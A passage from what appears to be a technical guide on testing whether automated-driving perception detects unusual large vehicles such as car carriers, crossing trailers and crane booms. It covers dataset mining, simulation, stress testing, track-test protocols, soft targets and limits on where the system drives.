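Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. In the full table, the eight viewing angles and four kinds of light form 32 pairs, so the team needs at least 32 approaches. A standard design, the orthogonal array, covers all the remaining pairs in the same 32 approaches.

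The small example has this weakness, since none of its tests has an empty carrier standing still at night. This kind of triple probably causes the trouble with car carriers, because the open frame, the poor light and the lack of movement each remove a different cue. In the full table, angle, light and load form 96 triples, so 32 approaches can cover at most a third of them, and covering every triple takes at least 96. A sensible compromise is to start from the pairwise set and add by hand the triples the team has reason to worry about.

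### Searching recorded drives

Text search is the easiest way to fill the table. Networks such as CLIP turn an image or a phrase into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training pushes the vectors of matching images and phrases to point in similar directions. The search software computes a vector for every stored image once. It then ranks the images by their similarity to a phrase such as "empty car transporter":

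similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and the result is 1 when they point the same way. The query can also be a picture of a car carrier, which helps when the team can't describe what makes a scene unusual.

Suppose an archive holds 36 million images, one per second for 10,000 hours, and 3,600 of them show a car carrier. A threshold that passes 90% of the carrier images and 0.1% of the rest returns 3,240 images with carriers and about 36,000 without. At two seconds per image, a person can sort these in 22 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for the whole archive.

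Harder searches take more human time. To build its benchmark, *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first used a language model to match video tags to types of unusual event. Five annotators then spent four months checking and labelling the clips from one source, which yielded 314 clips. The finished benchmark has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories.

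Text and image search also favours vehicles that are easy to recognise. The 10% of carriers that fall below the threshold are likely to be dark, distant or half hidden, and a camera detector probably has trouble with the same ones. A test set built only from search results will make the detector look better than it is.

### Disagreement between sensors: CODA

Mining by disagreement avoids this bias because it looks for objects that one sensor registers and another can't explain. The best-known example is the dataset that Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, built from three public driving datasets. They were after corner cases, by which they meant unfamiliar objects that block the car's way or are about to. (Some researchers reserve the term for rare combinations of ordinary conditions, which would describe most cells of the carrier table.)

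The software needs only raw camera and lidar data. It deletes the lidar points on the ground, groups the remaining points into clusters and draws a box around each cluster in the camera image. Next it discards boxes that lie mostly on background, using a network that labels each pixel as road, building, vegetation and so on. Finally it discards boxes that match an object found by an ordinary camera detector. The remaining boxes mark solid objects that the lidar registered but the camera detector did not recognise.

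The software ruled out nearly 90% of the scenes in a dataset of one million. People examined the rest and kept 1,057, or about 1% of them. Li and colleagues added 443 scenes from two smaller datasets, for a total of 1,500 scenes containing 5,937 objects in 34 classes.

Li and colleagues tested standard detectors of the time and averaged each one's recall over overlap thresholds from lenient to strict. None exceeded 12.8%, even though a box counted whatever class the detector assigned it. The detector that scored 12.8% had reached 40.4% on its own dataset.

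The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it never provided much evidence about trucks, since most of CODA's objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar items. The score is also low partly because, in most of the scenes, the software had already removed every object that an ordinary detector found, which left objects that were bound to be hard for similar detectors. The detector that scored 12.8% overall scored only 10.2% on those scenes.

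CODA's method can also miss large vehicles. If the pixel-labelling network mistakes the side of a trailer for a wall, or a boom for a pole, the software discards the object as background. In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues show an overturned white bus that a network of the same design labelled as a building, although they had trained theirs without a bus class. Li and colleagues also tested their software on scenes they had chosen without it. At 50% overlap, it found 44.9% of the objects that were large in the image, more than five times as many as an ordinary detector but still less than half.

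### Running a candidate model silently

A manufacturer can also search for test cases while its cars are driving. In what developers often call shadow mode, the cars run a candidate version of the perception software alongside the current one, but only the current version controls the car. When the two versions disagree about whether something is in the lane, the car saves and uploads the recording. It can also save a recording when the driver steers around a space that the candidate reports as empty.

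Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 car carriers. The current version misses 20, the candidate misses 10, and 6 of these are the same carriers.

| | Candidate detects | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current version detects | 976 | 4 |
| Current version misses | 14 | 6 |

The disagreements produce 18 recordings. The recordings of the four carriers that only the candidate missed are the most valuable, because they show what the update would break. The six carriers that both versions missed are recorded only if the driver reacts. Silent running therefore works well for comparing two versions, but it can't measure either one's miss rate. It also can't show what would have happened if the candidate had been driving, because if the car had braked earlier, its sensors would have recorded the next few seconds from a different position.

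### Newer datasets

Later datasets cover more kinds of object. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model that accepts images to pick unusual scenes from five driving datasets, and people then checked its choices. The resulting 2,000 scenes contain 6,597 labelled unusual objects in 206 classes. BEVFusion, a closed-set detector that uses camera and lidar, had an average recall of 59.9% on familiar kinds of object and 0.0% on unfamiliar ones. The best open-world detector reached 12.7% on unfamiliar ones.

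The result is zero partly because Xia and colleagues count a detection only if its name closely matches the label. To judge whether a car would brake, a team would have to rescore the same output, ignoring the names.

*SDAC* is more relevant to large vehicles. Gong and colleagues made its images in the CARLA simulator and left trucks and buses out of the training data. They tested two detectors designed to report unknown objects on 377 images, each with one truck or bus. OpenDet had an average precision of 55.5% and ORE 0.04%. But ORE labelled 284 of the trucks and buses as familiar objects, and Gong and colleagues say that it could not distinguish them from cars. A vehicle would probably brake for a bus labelled "car", so the two detectors may differ much less on the road than they do in average precision.

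### Three ways to simulate a vehicle

Simulation can fill the cells of the coverage table that stay empty after every search. The oldest method is to insert a 3D model of the vehicle into an artificial world or into real recordings. The team knows exactly where the model is and can change one factor at a time. But a model with the wrong details can make the test too easy. For example, a simplified carrier with solid sides instead of rails would reflect far more simulated laser pulses than a real one. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) inserts virtual obstacles while a real car is driving, so the test includes the car's real brakes and steering.

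Scene reconstruction software fits a 3D representation to the images from a recorded drive, then renders the scene from a new position, for instance with the car half a lane to the left. The surroundings look real because they come from real images. However, the method needs at least one recording of a car carrier, and any side of it that the cameras never recorded will be blurred or wrong.

Generative networks can draw or edit images from a description, so producing varied test scenes takes little effort. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edited hazards into real nuScenes images and kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Another network checked the edits, and people rejected 5 of the 168 approved edits they inspected. Seven planners drove into the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. Adding the hazard changed their planned paths by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres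 on average.

These planners evidently responded too weakly, but the study can't show whether they would respond better to a real hazard. It changed only the images, so it would be an unfair test of a system that also relies on lidar, because the inserted object would not appear in the lidar data. In generated video, a carrier may also change length or gain an axle between frames, which could confuse a tracker in ways that no real truck would.

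### Checking simulation against the real object

A simulated car carrier is a useful test object if the detector fails on it when it would fail on a real one, and for the same reasons. Looking realistic to people is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore compares the distribution of a detector's performance on simulated images with the distribution on real ones. In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) pair each synthetic object with its real counterpart and compare the detector's results on the two. They demonstrated the method on rocks in images of lunar terrain.

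Pairing matters because equal averages can hide complete disagreement. Suppose a team photographs a real carrier from 100 positions, recreates each view in the simulator and gets these results:

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Real carrier detected | 65 | 15 |
| Real carrier missed | 15 | 5 |

The simulator matches the real miss rate of 20%, but it is almost no help in predicting which views are dangerous. Only 5 of the 20 real misses are also misses in simulation, and chance alone would give 4.

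The detector may miss both the real carrier and the synthetic one, but for different reasons. It might miss the real carrier because the road shows through its frame, and the synthetic one because its shadow looks wrong. The team can check by making the same change to both, such as covering the gaps in the frame with panels. If the detector then finds the real carrier but still misses the synthetic one, the gaps explain only the real miss.

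Finally, *Sim-on-Wheels* compared how the test car behaved around a real object and its digital copy. The car approached each from the same starting position, on the same planned path, and stopped without a collision both times. This is encouraging, but the car could detect that object, and a validation team mostly needs evidence about objects the car fails to detect.

### Closed-loop tests with unseen obstacles

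In a closed-loop test, the system's own steering and braking determine what it sees next, so a late detection can end in a simulated crash. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is such a test, built in CARLA from 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or an open road. The other keeps the same place and traffic but introduces something unfamiliar, such as an elephant in place of a pedestrian.

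Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. This is a relative change. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula:

change = 100 × (unfamiliar − familiar) / familiar

TransFuser++, a model that uses camera and lidar, succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones, a drop of 17.4 percentage points, or 22.2% in relative terms. The average drop across all seven models was 15 points. A rule-based driver that received the true position of every object succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

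The elephant made the headlines, for instance in the press report by Landymore, in *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, but animals caused relatively little trouble. The table shows the average change in a score that combines success with driving quality, for the four strongest models:

| What is unfamiliar | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Objects that don't affect the car | −4% |
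| Something ahead that requires braking, such as an animal | −7% |
| An obstacle to steer around | −34% |
| The required behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −54% |

The blocked roads are the closest match here to a carrier across the lane, because trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole width. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its score on them. In one run it detected the vehicle correctly but drove into it at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of all objects and so can't miss one, lost 69.5%. These were planning failures. Perception failed in other cases, such as when an obstacle was plainly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data but the model drew no box around it.

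The familiar route in each of the pairs behind the 69.5% was an open road with no obstacle. The figure therefore combines the effect of an unfamiliar obstacle with the difficulty of stopping for any blocked road, which the models had not practised. All seven are research models, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that results from CARLA carry over to real roads. They consider robustness in the simulator necessary but not sufficient.

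### Searching for failures

Instead of choosing every scenario by hand, a team can let an algorithm look for failures in the simulator. Adaptive stress testing treats each random event in a run, such as a gust of spray or a car that blocks the view, as a move in a game that the algorithm wins if the tested car crashes. It learns from earlier runs which moves bring the car closer to a crash. To keep it from winning with absurd events, each run gets a score:

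score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ − penalty

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the events. The penalty applies only if the run ends without a crash, and it grows with the distance by which the car missed. If the events are independent, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that they all happen, so the most likely crash scores highest.

Suppose the car hits a carrier when low sun coincides with a van hiding the carrier, each with a probability of 1 in 10. That run scores −4.6, the natural log of 1 in 100. Another crash requires the lidar to lose ten scans in a row, again at 1 in 10 each, and scores −23. The algorithm ranks the first crash higher, and developers should also fix it first.

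The number of crashes the algorithm finds is not a failure rate, because the algorithm searches for crashes. If it reports 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, they may all be variations on the same car carrier in the same low sun, and twice the computing time might have produced 200. A lower count after a software fix may mean that the car improved or that the algorithm got stuck.

Importance sampling can produce a rate, because it draws the scenarios at random from known probabilities. The team makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator than on the road, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

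failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed in scenario xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The probability of that scenario is p(xᵢ) on the road and q(xᵢ) in the simulator. In this invented example, half the runs use an empty carrier standing broadside at dusk:

| Encounter | Share on the road | Share in the simulator | Weight | Runs | Misses |
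|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty carrier, broadside, dusk | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
| All other large vehicles | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 1 |

The system missed 101 of 1,000 vehicles, or 10.1%. The weighted estimate of the miss rate is (100 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998) / 1,000, or about 0.22%. The one missed ordinary vehicle adds about ten times as much to this estimate as the 100 missed carriers. Without that miss, the estimate would have been 0.02%, so this team should have used more of its runs for ordinary encounters.

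The method also depends on how often each case occurs on the road, which has to come from fleet data. If empty carriers in that position make up 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%, the estimate nearly doubles to 0.40%. A vehicle that the simulator never generates adds nothing to the estimate, however often the system would miss it. Weighting also cannot correct the estimate if simulated carriers are easier to detect than real ones.

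### The held-out set

Before developers start tuning, the team should reserve part of the material for testing only. It has to keep all the material from the same vehicle, place or drive in one part. If frames from one approach to a carrier end up in both parts, the system can pass by remembering that carrier. For simulated cases, the team also has to use different 3D models for testing. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenarios or new objects, but allows models pretrained on large general image collections.

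Reserving whole locations for testing can greatly change the result. Xia and colleagues tested SparseBEV, a camera detector trained on nuScenes, on familiar kinds of object. Its average recall was 61.4% in scenes from nuScenes but 7.1% in scenes from other datasets, which came from other cities and used other camera arrangements. A held-out set drawn only from nuScenes would not have revealed this drop.

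A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its software on the same 100 held-out encounters, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. Each version has a 3.7% chance of missing at most one vehicle. If their misses are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version will do this well, and the team will be tempted to pick it and report a miss rate of 1% or less. Real versions share many of their misses, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. To avoid the problem, the team can choose between versions on one set and test only the chosen version on another.

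When the system fails on a held-out encounter, developers need the recording to find the fault, and once they have used it, the recording can no longer serve as a test. The team should replace it with a new encounter of the same kind, so the search for car carriers and cranes has to continue as long as the software keeps changing.

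## Track tests with truck-sized targets

A track test puts a complete car, with its own sensors, software and brakes, in front of a physical obstacle, so the result doesn't depend on how realistically a simulator produces radar or lidar data. But each run takes several minutes, which limits a team to perhaps a few hundred, and most of the standard programmes use theirs to test against replicas of an ordinary car.

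### How a run works

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tests cars approaching a stopped vehicle from behind at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. Its *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) requires the driver to start 200 to 250 metres away, reach the test speed, and then hold it within 1 km/h while staying within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane and keeping off the brake. The test takes place in daylight on a dry, straight track, with nothing else within 3 metres of the car's path.

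The targets are soft replicas of a car and a motorcycle, plus a real box trailer 16.1 metres long and 4.1 metres tall. The car and motorcycle are placed either in the centre of the lane or offset from it by a quarter of the test car's width. The trailer is always in the centre. Each combination of speed and position needs three valid runs.

Hitting the trailer would wreck the car, so the driver steers out of the lane as soon as the car gives a warning. If there is no warning, the driver steers away 1.75 seconds before impact, which is 34 metres from the trailer at 70 km/h. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in 24 metres, so a working AEB system might not have started to brake by then, and the trailer test therefore measures only the warning.

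A car earns points for slowing down before it reaches the soft targets, and for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact with any of the three targets. At 70 km/h, a warning at 2.1 seconds gives the driver just under 0.9 seconds to start braking hard. The maximum score is 54, including 6 points for the trailer. A "good" rating requires 49 points, so an otherwise perfect car can fail the trailer test at two of the three speeds and still be rated good. A car that never warns of the trailer can score up to 48, the top of the "acceptable" band.

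Averaging the three runs can also hide a late warning. Warnings at 2.4, 2.4 and 1.8 seconds average 2.2 and earn full points.

### Results by target

Until 2022, IIHS's vehicle-to-vehicle AEB test ran only at 20 and 40 km/h and only with a car target, and by the end every car tested was getting the top rating. IIHS and Transport Canada then took five 2021–22 models that qualified for that rating and drove them at up to 44 mph (71 km/h) towards 19 different vehicles and soft targets. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports the results, along with a separate study of more than 160,000 police-reported crashes involving 2016–20 models.

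| Vehicle ahead | Track runs with a warning | Fewer rear-end crashes in cars with warning and AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Car | About 9 in 10 (standard soft car) | 53% |
| Large vehicle | Fewer than 8 in 10 (school bus, fire truck, tractor-trailer, box trailer) | 38% (medium and heavy trucks) |
| Motorcycle | About 7 in 10 (soft targets) | 41% |

A top rating with the car target did not ensure good performance with large vehicles, even ones as common as a box trailer. Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems*, found that warnings for vehicles other than passenger cars also came later, and that the two laboratories' results agreed. Kidd suggested that the dimensions of very large vehicles confuse the algorithms. That is plausible, but the tests cannot confirm it because they recorded when the cars gave warnings, not what their detectors reported.

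The gap matters more than you would expect from the number of truck crashes. When a passenger vehicle rear-ends another vehicle, the struck vehicle is also a passenger vehicle in 97% of all crashes, but it is a truck or motorcycle in about 43% of fatal ones.

Newer cars seem to do better with the trailer. In 2024, IIHS published its first ratings under the tougher test, for ten small SUVs. AutoInformed lists one as good (the Subaru Forester), two as acceptable, three as marginal and four as poor. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that in a later round, even the poor-rated vehicles gave timely warnings in most runs with the car and the trailer. They struggled mainly with braking, which the trailer test does not include.

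### What the rules require

The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), FMVSS 127, allows no contact with the test target. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must stop by itself behind a stationary soft car target from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. It must also stop in time from 70 to 100 km/h when the driver brakes moderately one second after the warning. The rule does not specify the number of test runs.

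The target represents a passenger vehicle, and the rule defines a "lead vehicle" as one facing the same way in the same lane. The performance test therefore excludes a trailer across the lane, even though the rule's description of AEB includes collisions with vehicles and objects in general.

FMVSS 127 also tests for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying on the road, and then between two soft cars 4.5 metres apart, and must not brake noticeably in either case. Neither test resembles a bridge, and the rule forbids overhead structures on the test route. A manufacturer could pass both the braking and false-alarm tests with software that ignores every large stationary object except the back of a car. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers, commenting on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles, complained that an overpass's shadow had triggered braking.

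The rule is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed delaying this to September 2031, because preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in poor light. Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court. Their trade group calls the requirement to avoid collisions at up to 100 km/h unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. A mandatory braking test with a trailer is probably a long way off if the industry can't agree to that standard for the back of a car.

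UN Regulation No. 152, which covers AEB on cars in Europe and many other countries, also uses a passenger car or a soft replica of one as its vehicle target. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, tests heavy trucks, but as the vehicle that has to brake. In its *HGV Testing Media Protocol* (2025), the truck approaches a soft car. Test speeds are rising, according to AB Dynamics, a maker of test equipment. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *AB Dynamics unveils GST 120 Plus for EuroNCAP 2026 high-speed ADAS testing* reports the company's claim that Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols require a faster platform to carry the target.

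A Chinese trial used obstacles closer to those considered here. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car-information platform, drove 36 models with driver assistance switched on into staged hazards on a closed motorway, including an obstructing truck. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five of the six motorway scenarios. Critics disputed whether every car had faced the same conditions. A car that would hit the truck half the time has an even chance of passing a single run, so a ranking based on one attempt per scenario could change considerably if the tests were repeated. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance (Level 2) in September 2025.

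### What a soft target has to reproduce

Testing the brakes safely requires a target that the car can hit. In a conference paper on measuring such targets, Buller says they should not harm the driver or the car, should produce a realistic sensor response, and should be quick to reassemble after a crash. The realistic response is the difficult part because each sensor depends on different properties of the target.

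A test target needs the right outline and familiar details for a camera to recognise it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General description* (2024) lists a window, three lamps, a number plate, two reflectors and two tyres on the rear of the soft car in FMVSS 127. Makers are still adding details, such as the working tail lights for testing camera-based systems described in *AB Dynamics and DRI introduce active taillight system for Soft Car 360* (Awan, 2025).

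For radar, the target has to reflect about as much energy as the real vehicle, from similar places on its body and at every angle the test uses. Foam reflects little radar energy, so builders add material that reflects more. For lidar, the target needs surfaces in the right places, and they must reflect near-infrared light about as well as paint and glass do. The material must also keep its shape in the wind. FMVSS 127 allows the surface to flutter by at most 10 millimetres and the overall shape to distort by at most 25.

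Testers can check a target by measuring it with real sensors. NHTSA's *3D Surrogate Vehicle Scanning Event* (2016) invited manufacturers to measure a new soft car from several directions with their own radar, lidar and cameras. Similar sessions in Britain had already helped refine the target. Even so, Kidd and his co-authors found that soft targets representing the same vehicle did not always produce equivalent warnings. A pass with one target may not hold for another, let alone for the real vehicle.

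A soft car carrier would be harder to build. If a photograph of an empty carrier were printed on a fabric sheet, the rails and gaps would appear in the camera image, but the lidar pulses would all hit the fabric and register a solid wall. The lidar would therefore detect the copy far more easily than the real carrier. The copy needs foam rails of the right thickness with real gaps between them, and nothing behind the gaps that the real vehicle wouldn't have, such as a supporting frame.

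*NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research* (Svenson, 2025) describes a soft trailer that Dynamic Research, Inc. is developing for the agency, along with tests of its sensor response and its durability in impacts. The soft trailer could be used to measure whether cars brake for a trailer as well as warn of it, which the IIHS test does not measure.

### Shapes without a target

None of the targets in these programmes represents the obstacles in the table below.

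| Obstacle | Nearest standard test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer across the lane | IIHS trailer, seen from behind | The long side, the open space under it, and any sideways movement |
| Car carrier | IIHS trailer, seen from behind | Thin rails, gaps and carried cars |
| Overturned truck | IIHS trailer, seen from behind | A roof or underside facing the car, with wheels and lamps in the wrong places |
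| Crane boom over the lane | None | An obstacle with clear road beneath it |

Forkenbrock's presentation on NHTSA's soft targets explains why testing began with rear views. In a basic AEB test, the target only has to be accurate from behind, while intersection tests need one that is accurate from other angles as well. Crossing tests, such as those NHTSA ran after the Williston crash, don't show how much a trailer's shape adds to the problem.

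### A campaign for one carrier and one boom

A validation team could fill part of this gap itself. In the example below, the team borrows one car carrier and one mobile crane for the tests. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the required detection distance is 23 metres in the 50 km/h tests and 52 metres in the 80 km/h tests.

Most runs use real vehicles, because the purpose is to test how the sensors respond to them. The car starts at least 200 metres away so the team can log where detection begins. A separate braking system, triggered by GPS position, stops the car if it gets within 20 metres of the obstacle at 50 km/h or 45 metres at 80 km/h. By then the car has passed the required detection distance, so the run has already shown whether it detected the obstacle in time. In a smaller set of runs, the obstacles are soft replicas and the car must brake on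 its own.

| Obstacle | Conditions | Runs, at three each |
|---|---|---|
| Real carrier | 3 viewing angles × empty or full × day or night × 2 speeds | 72 |
| Real carrier, empty and broadside at dusk | 2 speeds | 6 |
| Real boom, 1.6 m above the lane | 2 viewing angles × day or night × 2 speeds | 24 |
| The same boom, 6 m above the lane | 2 viewing angles × day or night × 2 speeds | 24 |
| Soft copies of the empty carrier (broadside) and the low boom | 2 objects × day or night × 2 speeds | 24 |
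| Total | | 150 |

At ten minutes a run, this takes 25 hours, plus time to load the carrier and move the crane. The plan includes dusk runs only for the empty carrier because the right light may last half an hour, enough for three runs an evening. Testing the carrier at dusk in all 12 combinations of angle, load and speed would take 12 evenings.

A run with the carrier or the low boom passes if the system reports the obstacle continuously from the required distance until the car stops or the backup brakes come on. With the soft copies, the car must also stop without contact. A run under the raised boom passes if the car doesn't brake. The campaign includes these runs because a system that braked for everything would pass all the others.

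Failures are the most useful results. If the system misses the empty carrier in all three runs from one angle, the team has found a defect it can reproduce. The team can then look for the cause with the comparisons described earlier, such as putting an ordinary car in the same position or covering the gaps between the rails.

A clean result is weaker evidence than 150 passes might suggest. By the zero-failure bound, three passes in one condition rule out, with 95% confidence, only a miss rate above 63%. Three runs have a seven-in-eight chance of exposing a system that misses the carrier half the time in that condition, but only a 27% chance if it misses one time in ten. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate in a single condition is below 10% takes 29 clean runs. A sensible team would do that many in the condition that worries it most, probably the empty carrier broadside at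 night, and accept three runs elsewhere. The same arithmetic applies to the three runs in the IIHS protocol.

Pooling the runs doesn't help much in estimating the miss rate for other carriers, because all 78 runs with the real carrier use the same vehicle. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 9 independent encounters, and the upper limit on the miss rate for carriers in general is about 28%. That limit holds only if the team picked its carrier at random from those on the road and tested it in conditions that reflect real traffic. A team that picks the hardest conditions will find more faults but can't use the results to estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving.

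The false-alarm runs provide even weaker evidence. After 24 clean passes under the raised boom, the system might still brake for one such structure in nine. A car that braked that often on a motorway would be unusable, so evidence on false alarms has to come mainly from road driving.

Detection distances are more informative than pass results. Suppose the system reports the empty carrier from 140 metres in every daytime run but from only 55 metres at night. Every run at 80 km/h counts as a pass, but at night the system has only 3 metres to spare. The daytime distance would also be enough for 110 km/h, which requires 93 metres, although the team never drove that fast.

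The team can also use the detection distances to assess shapes it hasn't tested. It could fit the soft carrier with rails 20, 10 and 5 centimetres deep and record where detection begins for each. If the distance falls from 130 metres to 120 and then to 40, carriers with rails of 10 centimetres or more are probably safe at 80 km/h in similar light, and thinner ones need their own tests. The same approach works for the height of a boom or the darkness of its paint. It doesn't work for features the team never varied, so tests with a solid, brightly painted boom provide almost no evidence about a dark lattice one.

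## Limiting where, when and how fast the system drives

In the track-test example, the system reported the empty car carrier from 140 metres by day but from only 55 metres at night. Improving night-time detection could take months. Until then, the developers can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the car always has room to stop for such a carrier.

The stopping-distance formula, solved for speed, gives the highest speed v at which the car can stop within a detection distance D:

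v = a × (√(t² + 2D / a) − t)

With the same half-second delay t and braking a of 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle can stop within 55 metres from about 82 km/h. That distance comes from a few runs with one carrier, so the team should leave a margin. If it allows for carriers that the system reports only from 45 metres, the limit drops to 73 km/h, which the team might round down to 70.

A car can drive at 70 km/h on most country roads without trouble. On a motorway at night, faster traffic might run into it from behind, so the team would probably keep the system off motorways after dark. ISO's standard 34503 has a format for such rules, which can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another:

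| Rule | Form | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways by day, up to 130 km/h | Inclusion | Map, clock, light sensor |
| Other roads at night, up to 70 km/h | Conditional | Map, clock, light sensor |
| Motorways at night | Exclusion | Map, clock, light sensor |
| Port roads and work zones | Exclusion | Map, and cameras for zones missing from the map |
| Open-deck car carriers | Exclusion | Only by recognising one |

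### Naming a type of vehicle

The last rule can at least be written within existing standards. ISO 34503 and PAS 1883, a 2020 specification from the British standards body BSI, both sort conditions into scenery (roads and temporary structures), environmental conditions (including rain and light) and dynamic elements (the car itself and other traffic). ISO 34503 also lets developers extend the taxonomy, so a team could add "open-deck car carrier" as a kind of truck.

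A crane is harder to classify, because one driving along the road is another road user, but one standing on the verge with its boom over the lane might be better described as part of a work zone. Vehicle types also describe the system's weakness only roughly. If the track tests show that the system has trouble with thin rails in poor light, excluding car carriers rules out some that it detects well and leaves in other open-framed trailers that it may not detect well.

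### What each limit achieves

Excluding ports, vehicle depots and work zones lowers the system's exposure to car carriers and cranes, which are common there. The system can still encounter a carrier delivering to a dealer in town or one that has broken down on the motorway.

Excluding roads with cross traffic removes most encounters with crossing trailers, and traffic counts give an idea of how many. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways along 5 miles of the highway at Delray Beach, where a car drove under a crossing trailer in 2019. The truck was 68.4 feet long and was crossing two 12-foot lanes at about 11 mph, which takes nearly 6 seconds. It had come from a farm driveway that about 100 large vehicles use each day. If half of them cross the southbound lanes as slowly, they block the lanes for about 300 seconds a day, and a car passing at a random moment would find a truck there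 about once in 300 passes. The true figure should be lower because truck drivers normally wait for a gap.

A speed cap shortens the distance at which the system must detect an obstacle, but it doesn't change the number of encounters per mile. Some detections that would have come too late at a higher speed now come in time, and the remaining collisions are less severe. If the system never reports a crane boom, driving slower won't make it do so, but it gives a supervising driver more time to notice the boom.

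Driving only in daylight can instead increase the detection distance. This helps cameras most, and helps much less with a lidar that misses the rails day and night.

### A worked example

The risk from one kind of encounter is a product:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × miss rate × chance that a miss leads to a crash

In this example, a robotaxi fleet meets one large vehicle in its path every 500 miles, or 2,000 per million miles. All the inputs are illustrative. A report that comes too late counts as a miss.

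| Encounter | Per million miles | Miss rate | Chance that a miss leads to a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer crossing at a junction | 60 | 2% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Carrier or crane in a port or work zone | 20 | 5% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Carrier or crane on any other road | 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Other large vehicle | 1,900 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 1.40 |

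The team first excludes ports, work zones and roads with cross traffic. If the fleet still drives a million miles, all on the remaining roads, and the other rates stay the same, the top two rows disappear and the total falls to 0.60.

It then adds a speed cap. Suppose the cap cuts the miss rate for carriers and cranes from 5% to 2%, because three percentage points were late reports that now come in time, and halves the miss rate for other large vehicles. Carriers and cranes now cause 0.20 crashes per million miles and other large vehicles 0.05, for a total of 0.25. Together, the two limits have removed about 80% of the risk. Carriers and cranes on ordinary roads, which made up 1% of the original encounters, now account for about 80% of the remaining risk.

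Doubling any one of the three inputs for a kind of encounter doubles its risk, so the input that dominates is the one the team knows least well. The next table varies one input at a time, with both limits in place:

| Input | Plausible range | Total crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with carriers and cranes, per million miles | 10 to 40 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Chance that a miss leads to a crash | 20% to 100% | 0.10 to 0.50 |
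| Miss rate for carriers and cranes | 0.1% to 28% | 0.06 to 2.85 |

The miss rate affects the crash estimate far more than the other inputs do. The track campaign could not rule out a miss rate as high as 28% for carriers in general, even though no run produced a miss. If the true rate is that high, the restricted fleet would crash twice as often as the team had estimated for the unrestricted one. The team would therefore gain more from testing a wider range of carriers than from counting them more precisely.

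The example also assumes that the excluded miles are not driven elsewhere. Passengers still need to reach their destinations, so a car barred from the motorway may take a road with traffic lights and farm driveways. It could then encounter crossing trucks at moderate speed instead of stopped trucks at high speed, so the team has to calculate the risk for both routes.

### Keeping the car inside its limits

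The simplest way to enforce a limit is to check the car's position against a stored map of permitted roads and prevent the driving system from switching on anywhere else. This check doesn't depend on what the sensors detect ahead. The NTSB noted in 2020 that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on.

Road authorities can announce planned work zones in advance, but the map won't show a crane that arrived after its last update. If the map in the example lacks one in ten of the work zones and port roads, the fleet still has 2 of the 20 encounters there per million miles. At the original rates, those 2 encounters cause only 0.02 crashes, so the missing sites matter less in this example than the carriers on ordinary roads.

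The car has to monitor changing conditions as it drives. A light sensor can detect dusk, the wipers' rain sensor can detect rain, and the distance at which lidar still gets returns from road signs gives some indication of fog. The team has to set a threshold for each, with enough margin for the car to react before conditions become too difficult.

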